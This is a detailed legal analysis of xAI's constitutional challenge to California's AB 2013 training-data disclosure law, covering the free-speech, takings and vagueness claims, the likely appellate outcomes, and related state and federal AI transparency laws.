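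xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14 points, while IBM scored 95. In the index's report on xAI, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the company received zero for disclosing its five largest sources of public datasets. Its 2026 European form didn't improve on this. In the space for listing large public datasets, xAI wrote only that its main source was publicly available material from the internet.

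IBM's score suggests that a commercial developer can be much more open and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to companies that want reassurance about legal risk, so it may gain more from openness than xAI would.

### Has California enforced the law?

There is no public sign that California has brought an enforcement case under AB 2013 or called any summary inadequate. At the end of November 2026, Popular AI still said only that a developer "could face" an enforcement action.

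The lawsuit gives the state a reason to delay enforcement. If California called xAI's summary inadequate, it would give xAI concrete evidence that the law requires more than the company wants to disclose. The state would also have to explain why OpenAI's very general summary was acceptable, or pursue several of the largest AI companies at once. After eleven months, developers still don't know whether a 270-word summary is enough to comply.

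### Little harm, but little benefit

The thin summaries help California argue that the law does xAI little harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the Ninth Circuit that xAI had already made a disclosure and "has not yet shuttered its doors". Sokhansanj says that if the attorney general accepts what OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, xAI would probably have to show why complying would burden it more than it burdened them.

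xAI can reply that its summary did no damage because the company left its secrets out, and California still won't say whether that version is enough.

The same summaries make it harder for California to show that the law directly advances its interest in informing buyers, as the Central Hudson test requires. OpenAI and xAI both disclosed that they used public data, third-party material and data from users, which doesn't help consumers choose between ChatGPT and Grok.

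California wants the court to measure the law's burden by the thin summaries and its benefit by fuller ones, while xAI wants the reverse. The panel should hold each side to a single reading of the law.

Companies can disclose useful information without giving much away. Bria did so when it said it used only licensed images. A company could also say plainly whether it used copyrighted material, or give a size range narrow enough to be useful. California's best argument may be that AB 2013 already requires definite answers like these and that companies haven't given them. To argue this, the attorney general would have to say that the posted summaries fall short, which his office has so far avoided doing.

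## Does the law take trade secrets or leave developers guessing?

xAI's takings and vagueness claims are both weaker than its free-speech claim, largely because nobody has settled how much detail AB 2013 requires. If a developer can get by with naming broad kinds of data, it gives rivals very little. If it has to name its suppliers, xAI may have a real secret to lose, but it hasn't yet told a court what that secret is.

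### When does forced publication become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use, such as land for a road, only if it pays "just compensation". A trade secret is also property, but its whole value depends on other people not knowing it. A patent owner publishes an invention and keeps the exclusive right to it for years, while the owner of a trade secret has no such right once the secret is out. A law that forces a company to publish a trade secret can therefore destroy the property completely.

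The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides. The agency later wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each batch of data.

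| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency had to keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data on stated terms | No |

In a per se taking, one of the two main kinds, the government appropriates or occupies property and owes compensation without any balancing of interests. The Supreme Court found one in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), where California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. That took away the growers' right to keep people out. xAI argues that a trade secret is little more than the right to keep people out, so forced publication should also be a per se taking.

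A regulatory taking leaves the owner in possession but restricts the property so severely that fairness requires payment. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let a railroad company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh three factors:

- how much economic harm the rule does to the owner
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment
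- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a seizure or an ordinary adjustment of benefits and burdens.

The railroad lost, partly because it could go on using the station as it always had.

xAI made both arguments in its motion, but the panel can hardly accept the per se one. In *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the per se rule to intangible property such as trade secrets, as xAI itself complained to the Supreme Court in March.

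The per se theory has some support elsewhere. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and let the state publish the lists if this might benefit public health. According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, this is the only time a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. One of the two judges in the majority called the law a per se taking, while the other reached the same result under *Penn Central*. Hattingh (2026) is therefore nearly right when he writes, in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, that to his knowledge nobody has ever won on the per se theory in a trade secrets case.

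### What would the summary give away?

xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning them. Its reasoning is that good models depend on good data, so a rival that learns where xAI gets its data will go and get the same data. Size would help a rival work out what it still lacks, and cleaning methods show what xAI thinks is worth keeping. Many of the sources may be public, but courts have held that an unusual combination of public information can be a trade secret.

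xAI's claim about cleaning methods is the easiest to answer. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether it cleaned its data and for what purpose, but not how. xAI more or less accepts this in its motion, which lists cleaning among the topics that would reveal secrets only if California demands more than a yes or a no. The claim about size is hard to maintain in full, since xAI has now published broad size ranges for a recent model's training data in Europe.

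Sources are a better subject for xAI. Its motion uses the example of legal data. Many developers would think of court websites, but fewer might use Justia, a free legal information site, or assemble a collection of lawyers' briefs. Suppose a company trained a legal model on all three and licensed the briefs from a supplier called Harbor Briefs. It could answer the law's question about "sources or owners" in at least two ways:

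- **General:** "Publicly available legal material and licensed documents."
- **Named:** "Federal and state court websites, Justia, and appellate briefs licensed from Harbor Briefs."

A rival could have guessed everything in the general answer. It can use the named answer to find the supplier, and unless the license is exclusive, Harbor Briefs will probably sell to the rival too. Naming Justia does less damage because any competent legal AI company has heard of it, though the rival does learn that somebody found it useful.

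A middle answer such as "court websites and licensed legal briefs" names no supplier but still reveals that briefs were worth paying for. This gives some support to xAI's argument on appeal that even a partial account of its sources would help competitors. But a rival still wouldn't know how many briefs the company used, how it mixed them with other data, or whether they improved the model. Hattingh likewise says a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering method. He adds that proving a summary gives rivals clues would not be enough to show a per se taking.

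Musser gives a reason to take clues more seriously in AI than in most industries. Outsiders can already probe a model to test whether particular data was in its training set, and a list of likely sources would presumably tell them where to start. People who know how a developer collects its data can also plant corrupted material where the developer will collect it, an attack called data poisoning. That risk is a reason for caution about publishing detailed lists, but it is a security problem whether or not the lists have value to competitors. Hattingh thinks information about sources could help the public judge the risk of such attacks.

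California replies, according to Popular AI, that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. That reply is convincing if the state accepts the general answer above, but if it would insist on something like the named one, some developers will have secrets at stake.

### Could xAI have expected a law like this?

The outcome in *Monsanto* depended on the company's expectations, and the outcome in *Stolfi*, an Oregon case, largely did too. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit held that drug manufacturers had no reasonable expectation that their secrets would stay confidential, because they had chosen to work in a highly regulated industry. The court also found no physical invasion of property, which weighed against a taking.

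xAI objects that pesticides and tobacco were highly regulated too, yet Monsanto and Philip Morris won. It has a point about tobacco, though the Boston court's decisions don't bind the Ninth Circuit. *Monsanto* helps it less. The company won only for the years when federal law explicitly guaranteed secrecy, and California never gave xAI any such guarantee.

When xAI began building models in the spring of 2023, AI was not a highly regulated industry, and hardly any American law dealt specifically with training data. In its opposition to the injunction, which xAI quotes, California argued that although generative AI was new, the company "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". This argument stretches *Stolfi* a good deal, because drug makers had been subject to detailed rules for decades, whereas almost any new industry that attracts attention can expect some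 regulation eventually.

Still, xAI had reason to expect regulation. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and for "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI". That June, the European Parliament voted to make developers of generative AI publish summaries of the copyrighted data they trained on. Musk's support for regulators doesn't necessarily mean he expected to have to publish a list of data sources, but the European proposal was close to what California later required, and it was public five months before xAI released the first Grok.

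Hattingh points out that California already makes companies disclose information about cleaning products, cookware and menstrual products, among other things. He also doubts that anyone could have relied on a tradition of keeping summaries of AI training data secret, since no such tradition existed.

The answer probably differs between versions of Grok. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 after Governor Newsom had signed AB 2013, so for those versions it is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because it knew the law's terms before it acted. Grok-1 came out before any legislator had introduced the bill, so it is more like Monsanto's data from before 1972, when the law neither required publication nor promised secrecy. xAI says general trade secret law gave it the assurance it needed. But a general federal law already barred officials from leaking Monsanto's trade secrets, and the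 Supreme Court held that this did not guarantee secrecy.

xAI can answer that Monsanto handed over its data in exchange for something, permission to sell pesticides, while xAI asked California for nothing. The state might say that disclosure is the price of doing business there, an argument Hattingh thinks has some merit. It runs into *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for some of a farmer's crop. *Horne* concerned actual raisins, though, and courts give regulators more room with intangible property.

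The argument is weakest for models that xAI released before the law existed because, as Hattingh notes, a company can't retroactively choose not to offer them in California. Sokhansanj also thinks the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen the takings claim.

AB 2013 differs from Oregon's law in another way that favors xAI. Oregon's agency decides case by case whether the public interest justifies publishing a trade secret, while California's law gives xAI no way to mark information as confidential. Massachusetts also screened disclosures, and it still lost. A panel could therefore follow *Stolfi* and still find the character of California's law worse, at least if the law requires developers to disclose any trade secrets.

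### Would xAI get an injunction or only money?

Even a clear taking might not entitle xAI to the order it wants, because the usual remedy for a taking is money. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block the federal law because the company could seek compensation afterwards, first through arbitration and then in court. The Court confirmed in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that judges generally shouldn't stop a taking when the owner has an adequate way to get paid.

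xAI replies that AB 2013 provides no way to pay anyone. Musser reads *Reilly* as turning on that gap, and recommends that legislators create an arbitration process to avoid it. But California's own constitution requires compensation for takings, and owners can sue for it in state court. Most such suits are about land. A judge would have a much harder time deciding what a list of data sources was worth, especially after everyone had read it, so xAI could argue that the remedy isn't adequate.

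xAI also argues that the law has no valid public purpose because it really benefits xAI's competitors. If that were right, the law would be invalid even if the state paid compensation. But the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *Monsanto*. The Court acknowledged that rival pesticide makers would benefit most directly from the data, and still found a public purpose in making it easier for them to enter the market.

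### How can a company prove a secret without revealing it?

Judge Bernal decided the takings claim on a threshold question, holding that xAI hadn't shown it had a trade secret to lose. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes him as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", but faulting xAI's pleading as "generalized, abstract".

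Ninth Circuit precedent requires a company to describe its trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land, Bernal noted that xAI's own complaint said "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". xAI called the remaining differences valuable but never alleged that its datasets were unique, much larger or smaller than its rivals', or cleaned in a distinctive way.

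The motion has the same weakness, because it describes what "some" developers may do with legal data and what "a developer" might assemble, not what xAI did. It includes more specific evidence of secrecy, such as confidentiality agreements and security tests, but a company can guard ordinary information carefully too. The law firm Jones Walker calls the trade secret argument the most intuitive of xAI's three and currently the weakest on the record.

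xAI has some excuse for being vague. Court filings are normally public, so a company that writes "our secret is that we license briefs from Harbor Briefs" has lost the secret before the judge can protect it. It can also cite *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company suing under federal trade secrets law generally doesn't have to pin down its secrets before the two sides exchange evidence. But that decision is about keeping a lawsuit alive. A company that wants a state law suspended has to show that it will probably win, and it can hardly do so without giving the judge an example.

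The standard way around this problem is to file the sensitive parts under seal. The judge and a limited group of opposing lawyers and experts read the full version, and the public gets one with the secrets blacked out. The Ninth Circuit requires "compelling reasons" for sealing documents that bear on the merits of an injunction, and protecting a trade secret is a classic example. xAI's own motion cites a protective order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an authors' copyright case in which the plaintiffs' lawyers could inspect OpenAI's training data under tight security. xAI cited the order as evidence that training data is valuable, but it is also evidence that a company can show such data to its opponents in court without disclosing it to competitors.

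With sealed evidence, xAI could have given Bernal:

- a real list of sources, marked to show which ones the public or its competitors already know about
- testimony from an engineer about what a particular source added to Grok's performance
- two draft summaries, one that it would willingly publish and one that it believes the law requires, with the secrets in the second highlighted.

The two drafts would have been especially useful because California would have had to say whether the shorter one was enough to comply. But the list might also have shown that xAI uses much the same sources as other AI developers.

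Sealed evidence probably can't save the claim in this appeal, because appeals courts normally consider only the evidence the trial judge had. xAI could submit it once the trial court proceedings resume and then ask Bernal for an injunction again.

### Is AB 2013 too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it requires, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside penalties against broadcasters for brief nudity and swearing because regulators had tightened their policy only after the broadcasts. Courts demand more clarity when a law affects speech or carries criminal penalties, though the Constitution doesn't require perfect clarity even for speech. AB 2013 affects speech, but the likely penalties are civil.

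xAI says the law leaves it guessing in several places. Bernal's answers come from the extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy.

| Wording or issue | xAI's question | Bernal's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "High-level summary" | Is that 100 words or 100 pages? | Perhaps unclear alone, but a precise list follows it |
| "Dataset" and "data point" | Does it mean every website and byte, or "the Internet" as a whole? | xAI uses "dataset" with ease in its own complaint and hasn't alleged that the industry finds it ambiguous |
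| "Including, but not limited to" | What else must a developer publish? | A list can be clear enough without being complete |
| "Train" and "development" | Does the law cover only training data, or everything a developer gathered along the way? | The court needs evidence about legislative intent and industry usage |
| Other companies' systems | Must a developer cover systems it licensed or built into its own? | xAI hasn't alleged that it has any |

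The judge's point about "dataset" is a bit too quick, because people can use a word easily and still not know how to count the things it describes. A crawl of the web could be one dataset or millions, and a "data point" could be a word, a page or a whole book. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asked in its complaint whether it could name "the Internet" as a source or had to list sources such as the "Library of Congress". That is a fair question, and the word's meaning in the industry doesn't answer it.

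But uncertainty about the right level of detail doesn't always invalidate a law. Many laws use words like "reasonable" and leave some borderline cases unclear. AB 2013 asks for a summary of "the datasets" together and allows ranges for their size, so a developer doesn't have to decide exactly where one dataset ends and the next begins. The developer can also state which unit it is using, as OpenAI did when it gave the size of its data in tokens.

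The open-ended list is a greater problem. Bernal relied on a Ninth Circuit rule that criteria aren't vague merely because they don't list factors. That rule makes sense for an official weighing an application, who has to exercise some judgment. It is less reassuring to a company that has answered all twelve questions and could still face a penalty for omitting a thirteenth item. But nobody seems to have suggested what that item would be, and a judge would probably be reluctant to punish a company for omitting something the law doesn't list.

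Bernal also wrote that xAI was challenging the law only as it applied to the company. The motion says the law is also vague on its face, so he seems to have missed part of the claim, unless xAI later dropped that argument. Addressing it probably wouldn't have changed the result, because his answers about the summary and the list would apply to any developer, and a company generally has trouble winning a facial challenge by arguing that the law confuses others.

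### Can the law be unclear and still demand secrets?

xAI's two claims pull against each other. To show a taking, it has to say that AB 2013 requires it to publish valuable details. To show vagueness, it has to say that nobody can tell how much detail the law requires. The motion deals with this by hedging. The law's provisions "appear to compel" xAI to reveal its sources, and other topics would do so "to the extent" that they demand more than a yes or no.

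Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and xAI's position can be stated coherently. If the law clearly requires details, it takes property. If the law is unclear, a cautious company will publish too much to avoid a penalty and lose its secrets anyway. Unclear disclosure laws do carry that second risk, although xAI itself responded to the uncertainty by publishing very little.

Combining the two claims works less well for a preliminary injunction, where xAI has to show that at least one of them will probably succeed. Doubt about whether the law requires developers to name their sources supports the vagueness claim but weakens the takings claim. If there is a 50% chance that the law requires named sources, and an independent 60% chance that xAI's list includes a real trade secret, the chance that the law forces xAI to disclose a secret is only 30%. The takings claim would also depend on whether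 California owes compensation for that disclosure.

California could weaken both xAI's takings and vagueness claims by issuing guidance that developers need to disclose only broad categories of sources. Federal courts consider how a state's enforcement agency interprets the law, so the guidance would make the law clearer, and developers that followed it would not have to name their suppliers. Guidance that required developers to name their sources would also make the law clearer, but it would create the concrete threat to xAI's secrets that Bernal found missing.

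## What would each possible ruling mean for other AI transparency laws?

The Ninth Circuit will probably leave AB 2013 in force, but how much that helps other AI transparency laws depends on the judges' reasons. States would have a strong precedent if the judges apply Zauderer review, but almost nothing to cite if they find only that xAI presented too little evidence.

Supporters most fear a ruling that puts nearly all disclosure laws under strict scrutiny. This panel would have trouble writing one because it has to follow the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions on phone notices, drug prices and carbon emissions, which don't bind the Supreme Court.

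### Published and unpublished rulings

The Ninth Circuit resolves roughly nine in ten appeals in short "unpublished" memoranda. Anyone can read these on the court's website, and lawyers can cite them, but judges in later cases don't have to follow them. An unpublished ruling would decide whether xAI gets its injunction but would settle little about other AI transparency laws.

A published opinion would be binding precedent on questions of law, but the panel's preliminary views of the facts would not be binding. If the panel thought the summaries would probably help customers, Judge Bernal could still find after a trial that they don't.

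The court will probably publish its opinion, since the legal question is new and important. But if the judges agree on the result and not on the reasons, they may find it easier to issue an unpublished memorandum.

### The realistic outcomes

The last column assumes a published opinion.

| Ruling | AB 2013 in the meantime | Effect on other disclosure laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirm because xAI brought too little evidence | Stays in force | Small, unless the court says that challengers must fill the gaps |
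| Affirm under Zauderer | Stays in force | Strong support for laws that require facts about products |
| Affirm under Central Hudson | Stays in force | Some support, but states need evidence for each law |
| Send back for Bernal to apply the correct burden of proof | Stays in force while he reconsiders | States must be ready to justify their laws early |
| Reverse under strict scrutiny | Suspended, perhaps only for xAI | A serious threat, depending on why the speech isn't commercial |
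| Reverse on trade secrets or vagueness alone | Suspended, perhaps only for xAI | Small |

Affirming on the thin record might have broader effects than it appears to. If the panel held that missing evidence counts against the company, every later challenger would need to bring studies and witnesses to win a preliminary injunction. That would help states a great deal, but it would also conflict with *Thalheimer*, so xAI would have good grounds to ask for a rehearing.

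Affirming under *Zauderer* would help states most, though the opinion's exact wording would matter. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says courts "apply rational basis review" to disclosures that qualify for *Zauderer*. If the panel adopted that phrase literally, companies challenging a disclosure law would have to disprove every conceivable reason for it. *NIFLA* put the burden on the state, so an opinion that went this far might not survive further review.

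The Central Hudson test is probably the easiest for a divided panel to adopt. But Transformer notes that even this intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis to sue. Each state would have to show a substantial interest behind its own law. That would be easier for a state that wrote its reasons into the statute, as Oregon did, than it is for California with AB 2013.

Benjamin Rashkovich, one of the lawyers behind the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief, told Transformer that a stream of injunction motions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". That could happen even if states eventually won most of the cases. An appeal takes about a year, and AI models change a lot in that time.

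#### Strict scrutiny could be narrow or broad

Reversing under strict scrutiny could do very different amounts of damage:

- The panel might say that the summaries are mostly about material other people created, and compare them to Scope 3 emissions. That would endanger laws about training data but hardly touch laws about a company's own safety practices.
- It might say that a company can be made to report to the state but not to publish a document on its own website. That would threaten SB 53 and many laws that have nothing to do with AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the ruling on Berkeley's phone notice.
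- It might accept xAI's claim that California was aiming at biased models. That would mainly hurt AB 2013, though it would also teach legislative staff to be careful about what they put in a bill analysis.

A ruling on trade secrets alone would do less harm to other laws because SB 53 already lets companies redact their trade secrets. A vagueness ruling would rest on AB 2013's loose wording, which California could fix with a standard form or clearer guidance. Transformer likewise reports that either ruling would probably threaten other AI transparency laws less than a First Amendment ruling would.

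### What happens after the ruling?

The losing side has 14 days to ask for a rehearing by the panel or en banc. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for an en banc rehearing, and they grant only a few each year. An en banc panel could overrule *CTIA* or *Stolfi*, so this is the earliest stage at which xAI could get the broad ruling it wants.

If xAI wins, California won't have to stop enforcing the law immediately, because a Ninth Circuit ruling normally takes effect when the court issues its mandate, seven days after the deadline for seeking a rehearing. A rehearing petition would delay the mandate further.

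Either side can then petition the Supreme Court, normally within 90 days. The justices often avoid cases that are still at a preliminary stage, although they took *NIFLA* at that point. They may prefer the Oregon drug-price case, which is further along. They could hold a petition in the xAI case until they had decided the Oregon one, then send the xAI case back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as they did with the case over Berkeley's phone notice.

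If the justices agree by about mid-January to hear the Oregon case, they could decide it by early summer 2027. Otherwise a decision would probably come in 2028.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the panel that its argument would hold even if the Supreme Court took the Oregon case, because it rests on two decisions from 2019, *CTIA* and *American Beverage*. But the Supreme Court's ruling in that case could undermine the argument. In its March brief, xAI asked the justices to limit the definition of commercial speech to speech that proposes a transaction. If they agreed, much of the reasoning in the 2019 decisions would no longer be valid in any state.

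Whoever wins the appeal, the lawsuit goes back to Bernal. The two sides would exchange evidence, and he would decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional. The loser could then appeal that decision, so a final ruling is unlikely before 2028.

### Facts about data and judgments about risk

AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose what they did. The best-known AI safety laws also require them to say what might go wrong, a requirement that is harder to defend in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to aim at "facts rather than judgments". A law that followed this advice could require developers to disclose where their training data came from, but not to assess the data for bias.

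California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires both. The developers it covers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments. Roughly, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

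No court has reviewed these duties under the First Amendment, but the Ninth Circuit's earlier cases suggest how it might treat them.

| What SB 53 makes developers disclose | Closest Ninth Circuit precedent | Difficulty for California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date, languages and intended uses | Facts about drugs in *Stolfi* | Low |
| Whether outside evaluators took part | Emissions from a company's own operations | Fairly low |
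| Serious safety incidents, reported to the state | Reports to Oregon's agency in *Stolfi* | Fairly low |
| The company's own safety procedures | Remarks about existing policies in *X Corp.* | Uncertain |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Reports on harm to children in *NetChoice*, and on climate risk in *Sanchez* | High |

The last row is the worst for California. A developer who states how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon is making a prediction, and the Ninth Circuit has now applied strict scrutiny to predictions about children and the climate.

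California can reasonably reply that a safety framework is a policy each company writes for itself, and that the court accepted in *X Corp.* that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech. Deaths and financial losses are also less political subjects than hate speech.

But AB 2013 has a clearer connection with customers than SB 53 does. People may choose a chatbot partly because of the data it was trained on, but hardly anyone chooses one because it is less likely to help a terrorist, and the people at risk may never have used the product. If the panel decides that even training-data summaries aren't commercial speech, SB 53's frameworks will be hard to defend.

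They might still survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths, unlike helping people compare chatbots, is surely a compelling interest. So SB 53 is more likely than AB 2013 to face strict scrutiny and also more likely to pass it. But California would have to show that public frameworks reduce the danger and that confidential reports wouldn't do nearly as well.

A First Amendment ruling against SB 53's frameworks wouldn't necessarily affect the parts of the law that don't depend on publication, notably its whistleblower protections.

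### New York and Illinois

The Ninth Circuit's opinion won't bind courts in New York or Illinois, but Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026) reasonably argues that a ruling against AB 2013 would give other companies a "powerful template" for challenging laws elsewhere.

Both states have laws that DLA Piper (2026) describes as very similar to SB 53 in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits.

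| Law | Status | What large developers must disclose | Federal appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incidents | Ninth Circuit |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Second Circuit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with yearly outside audits | Seventh Circuit |
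| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Proposed in the US House | Data sources, training methods and collection of user data | Depends on where a company sues |

New York's legislature originally wanted audits as well. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state dropped them after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, or 7 July according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

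The audits may be easier to defend than the frameworks. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published standards, which is a more factual question than whether those standards are safe enough. Public companies already pay for audits of their accounts, and few people think this violates free speech.

Older decisions from the two appeals courts also separate facts from opinions. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit allowed Vermont to require labels on lamps that contain mercury, even though nobody had misled customers about the mercury. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois law that made sellers put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The court thought that whether a game was sexually explicit was much more a matter of opinion than whether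 a product contained a particular chemical.

A list of training data looks more like the mercury label, and an assessment of catastrophic risk looks somewhat more like the sticker. The comparison isn't exact, because Illinois wrote the message on the sticker, while SB 315 lets a developer use its own words. Still, a developer challenging SB 315 would probably cite *Blagojevich*, which already binds the federal courts in Illinois, before anything the Ninth Circuit says about AB 2013.

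The three safety laws are similar, which gives them some protection. Davis Wright Tremaine says that together they have created a de facto national standard. If a court suspended SB 53, the largest developers would still have to publish frameworks for New York and later Illinois, and Californians could read those online. None of these laws closely copies AB 2013's twelve topics, so training-data summaries have less backup within the United States.

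### The federal bills

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set disclosure rules for "high-impact" foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in June 2026 that members of both parties had recently introduced the bill. Developers would have to disclose where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users.

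The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a federal law would be subject to the same three tests. An opinion applying Zauderer to AB 2013 would be very useful to the bill's supporters, because both measures mostly require factual disclosures. But the bill's question about how models are trained goes further than AB 2013 and would give developers a stronger trade secrets argument.

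A company could challenge the FTC's rules outside the Ninth Circuit. xAI's parent, SpaceX, is based in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit hears appeals. That court is very conservative, but not obviously more likely to strike down a disclosure rule. In 2023 it applied Zauderer to a federal rule that made public companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, and rejected the First Amendment challenge. It later threw out the rule for other reasons.

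Another proposal is a draft bill from two House members, one from each party. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase could plausibly cover a law about training data. If Congress passed something like this, AB 2013 might stop applying before the courts decided whether it was constitutional.

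### How worried should supporters be?

William Simpson (2026) wrote in an analysis for the privacy association IAPP that the case could set a precedent that invalidates or at least "defangs all kinds of transparency laws across the nation". Transformer warned that if the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including ones unrelated to AI.

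Others think xAI will probably lose. Rashkovich expects the courts to lean toward California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the same brief, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low". He compared the case to an existential risk because he thinks a win for xAI is unlikely but would have terrible consequences.

The two forecasts are compatible, and MacKenzie holds both. Suppose xAI has a 20% chance of winning the appeal, and a quarter of its possible wins would rest on grounds broad enough to threaten most disclosure laws. The chance of such a ruling is then 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the share of broad wins should be fairly low, because a three-judge panel can't overrule *CTIA*, *Stolfi* or *Sanchez*. It can only explain why AB 2013 is different, which would usually leave many other laws unaffected.

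Advocates also have some reason to stress the worst case, since they want people to join their side. MacKenzie said openly that the group wanted to "mobilize". The warning could still be right, but the Oregon petition is probably the greater danger, because the Supreme Court could use it to narrow the definition of commercial speech nationwide without ever considering training data.

### xAI's other lawsuit, in Colorado

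On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over a 2024 law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. The law, due to take effect on 30 June, included some disclosure duties, but xAI's challenge went much further than its case against AB 2013. The company argued that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). If a court accepted that, states would have trouble regulating what models do as well as what companies say about them.

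The Justice Department soon joined in on xAI's side, relying on equal protection rather than free speech. It said Colorado was forcing companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while permitting some discrimination in the name of diversity. That argument doesn't apply to AB 2013, which doesn't require developers to change their models.

The two sides then agreed to wait. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a future injunction ruling, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes. Colorado repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

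HR Dive (2026) reported that the agreed terms gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopted new legislation or rules to seek an injunction or amend its complaint. Counting from 14 May would put that deadline around 11 June. But *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that in early October the suit was still pending, enforcement was suspended, and a hearing on the state's new rules was planned for 26 October.

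Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, so the California ruling won't control the case there. The more useful lesson for xAI may be that Colorado rewrote its law within five weeks of the lawsuit, before any judge had ruled on whether the old version was constitutional.

### Could Washington override state disclosure laws?

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) see the Colorado intervention as part of the same policy. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A win for xAI would make it much easier for the department to put AB 2013 in that category.

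An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but Congress can, and so can an agency acting within powers that Congress gave it. The order's most relevant instruction for AB 2013 and SB 53 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the next day that it would begin doing so (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

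The FCC probably doesn't have this power. Bonta joined other attorneys general in opposing an earlier FCC inquiry into state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). They said the state laws weren't "remotely related" to limiting who may enter or operate telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Almost every business uses the internet, so a chatbot's use of it is weak grounds for FCC authority.

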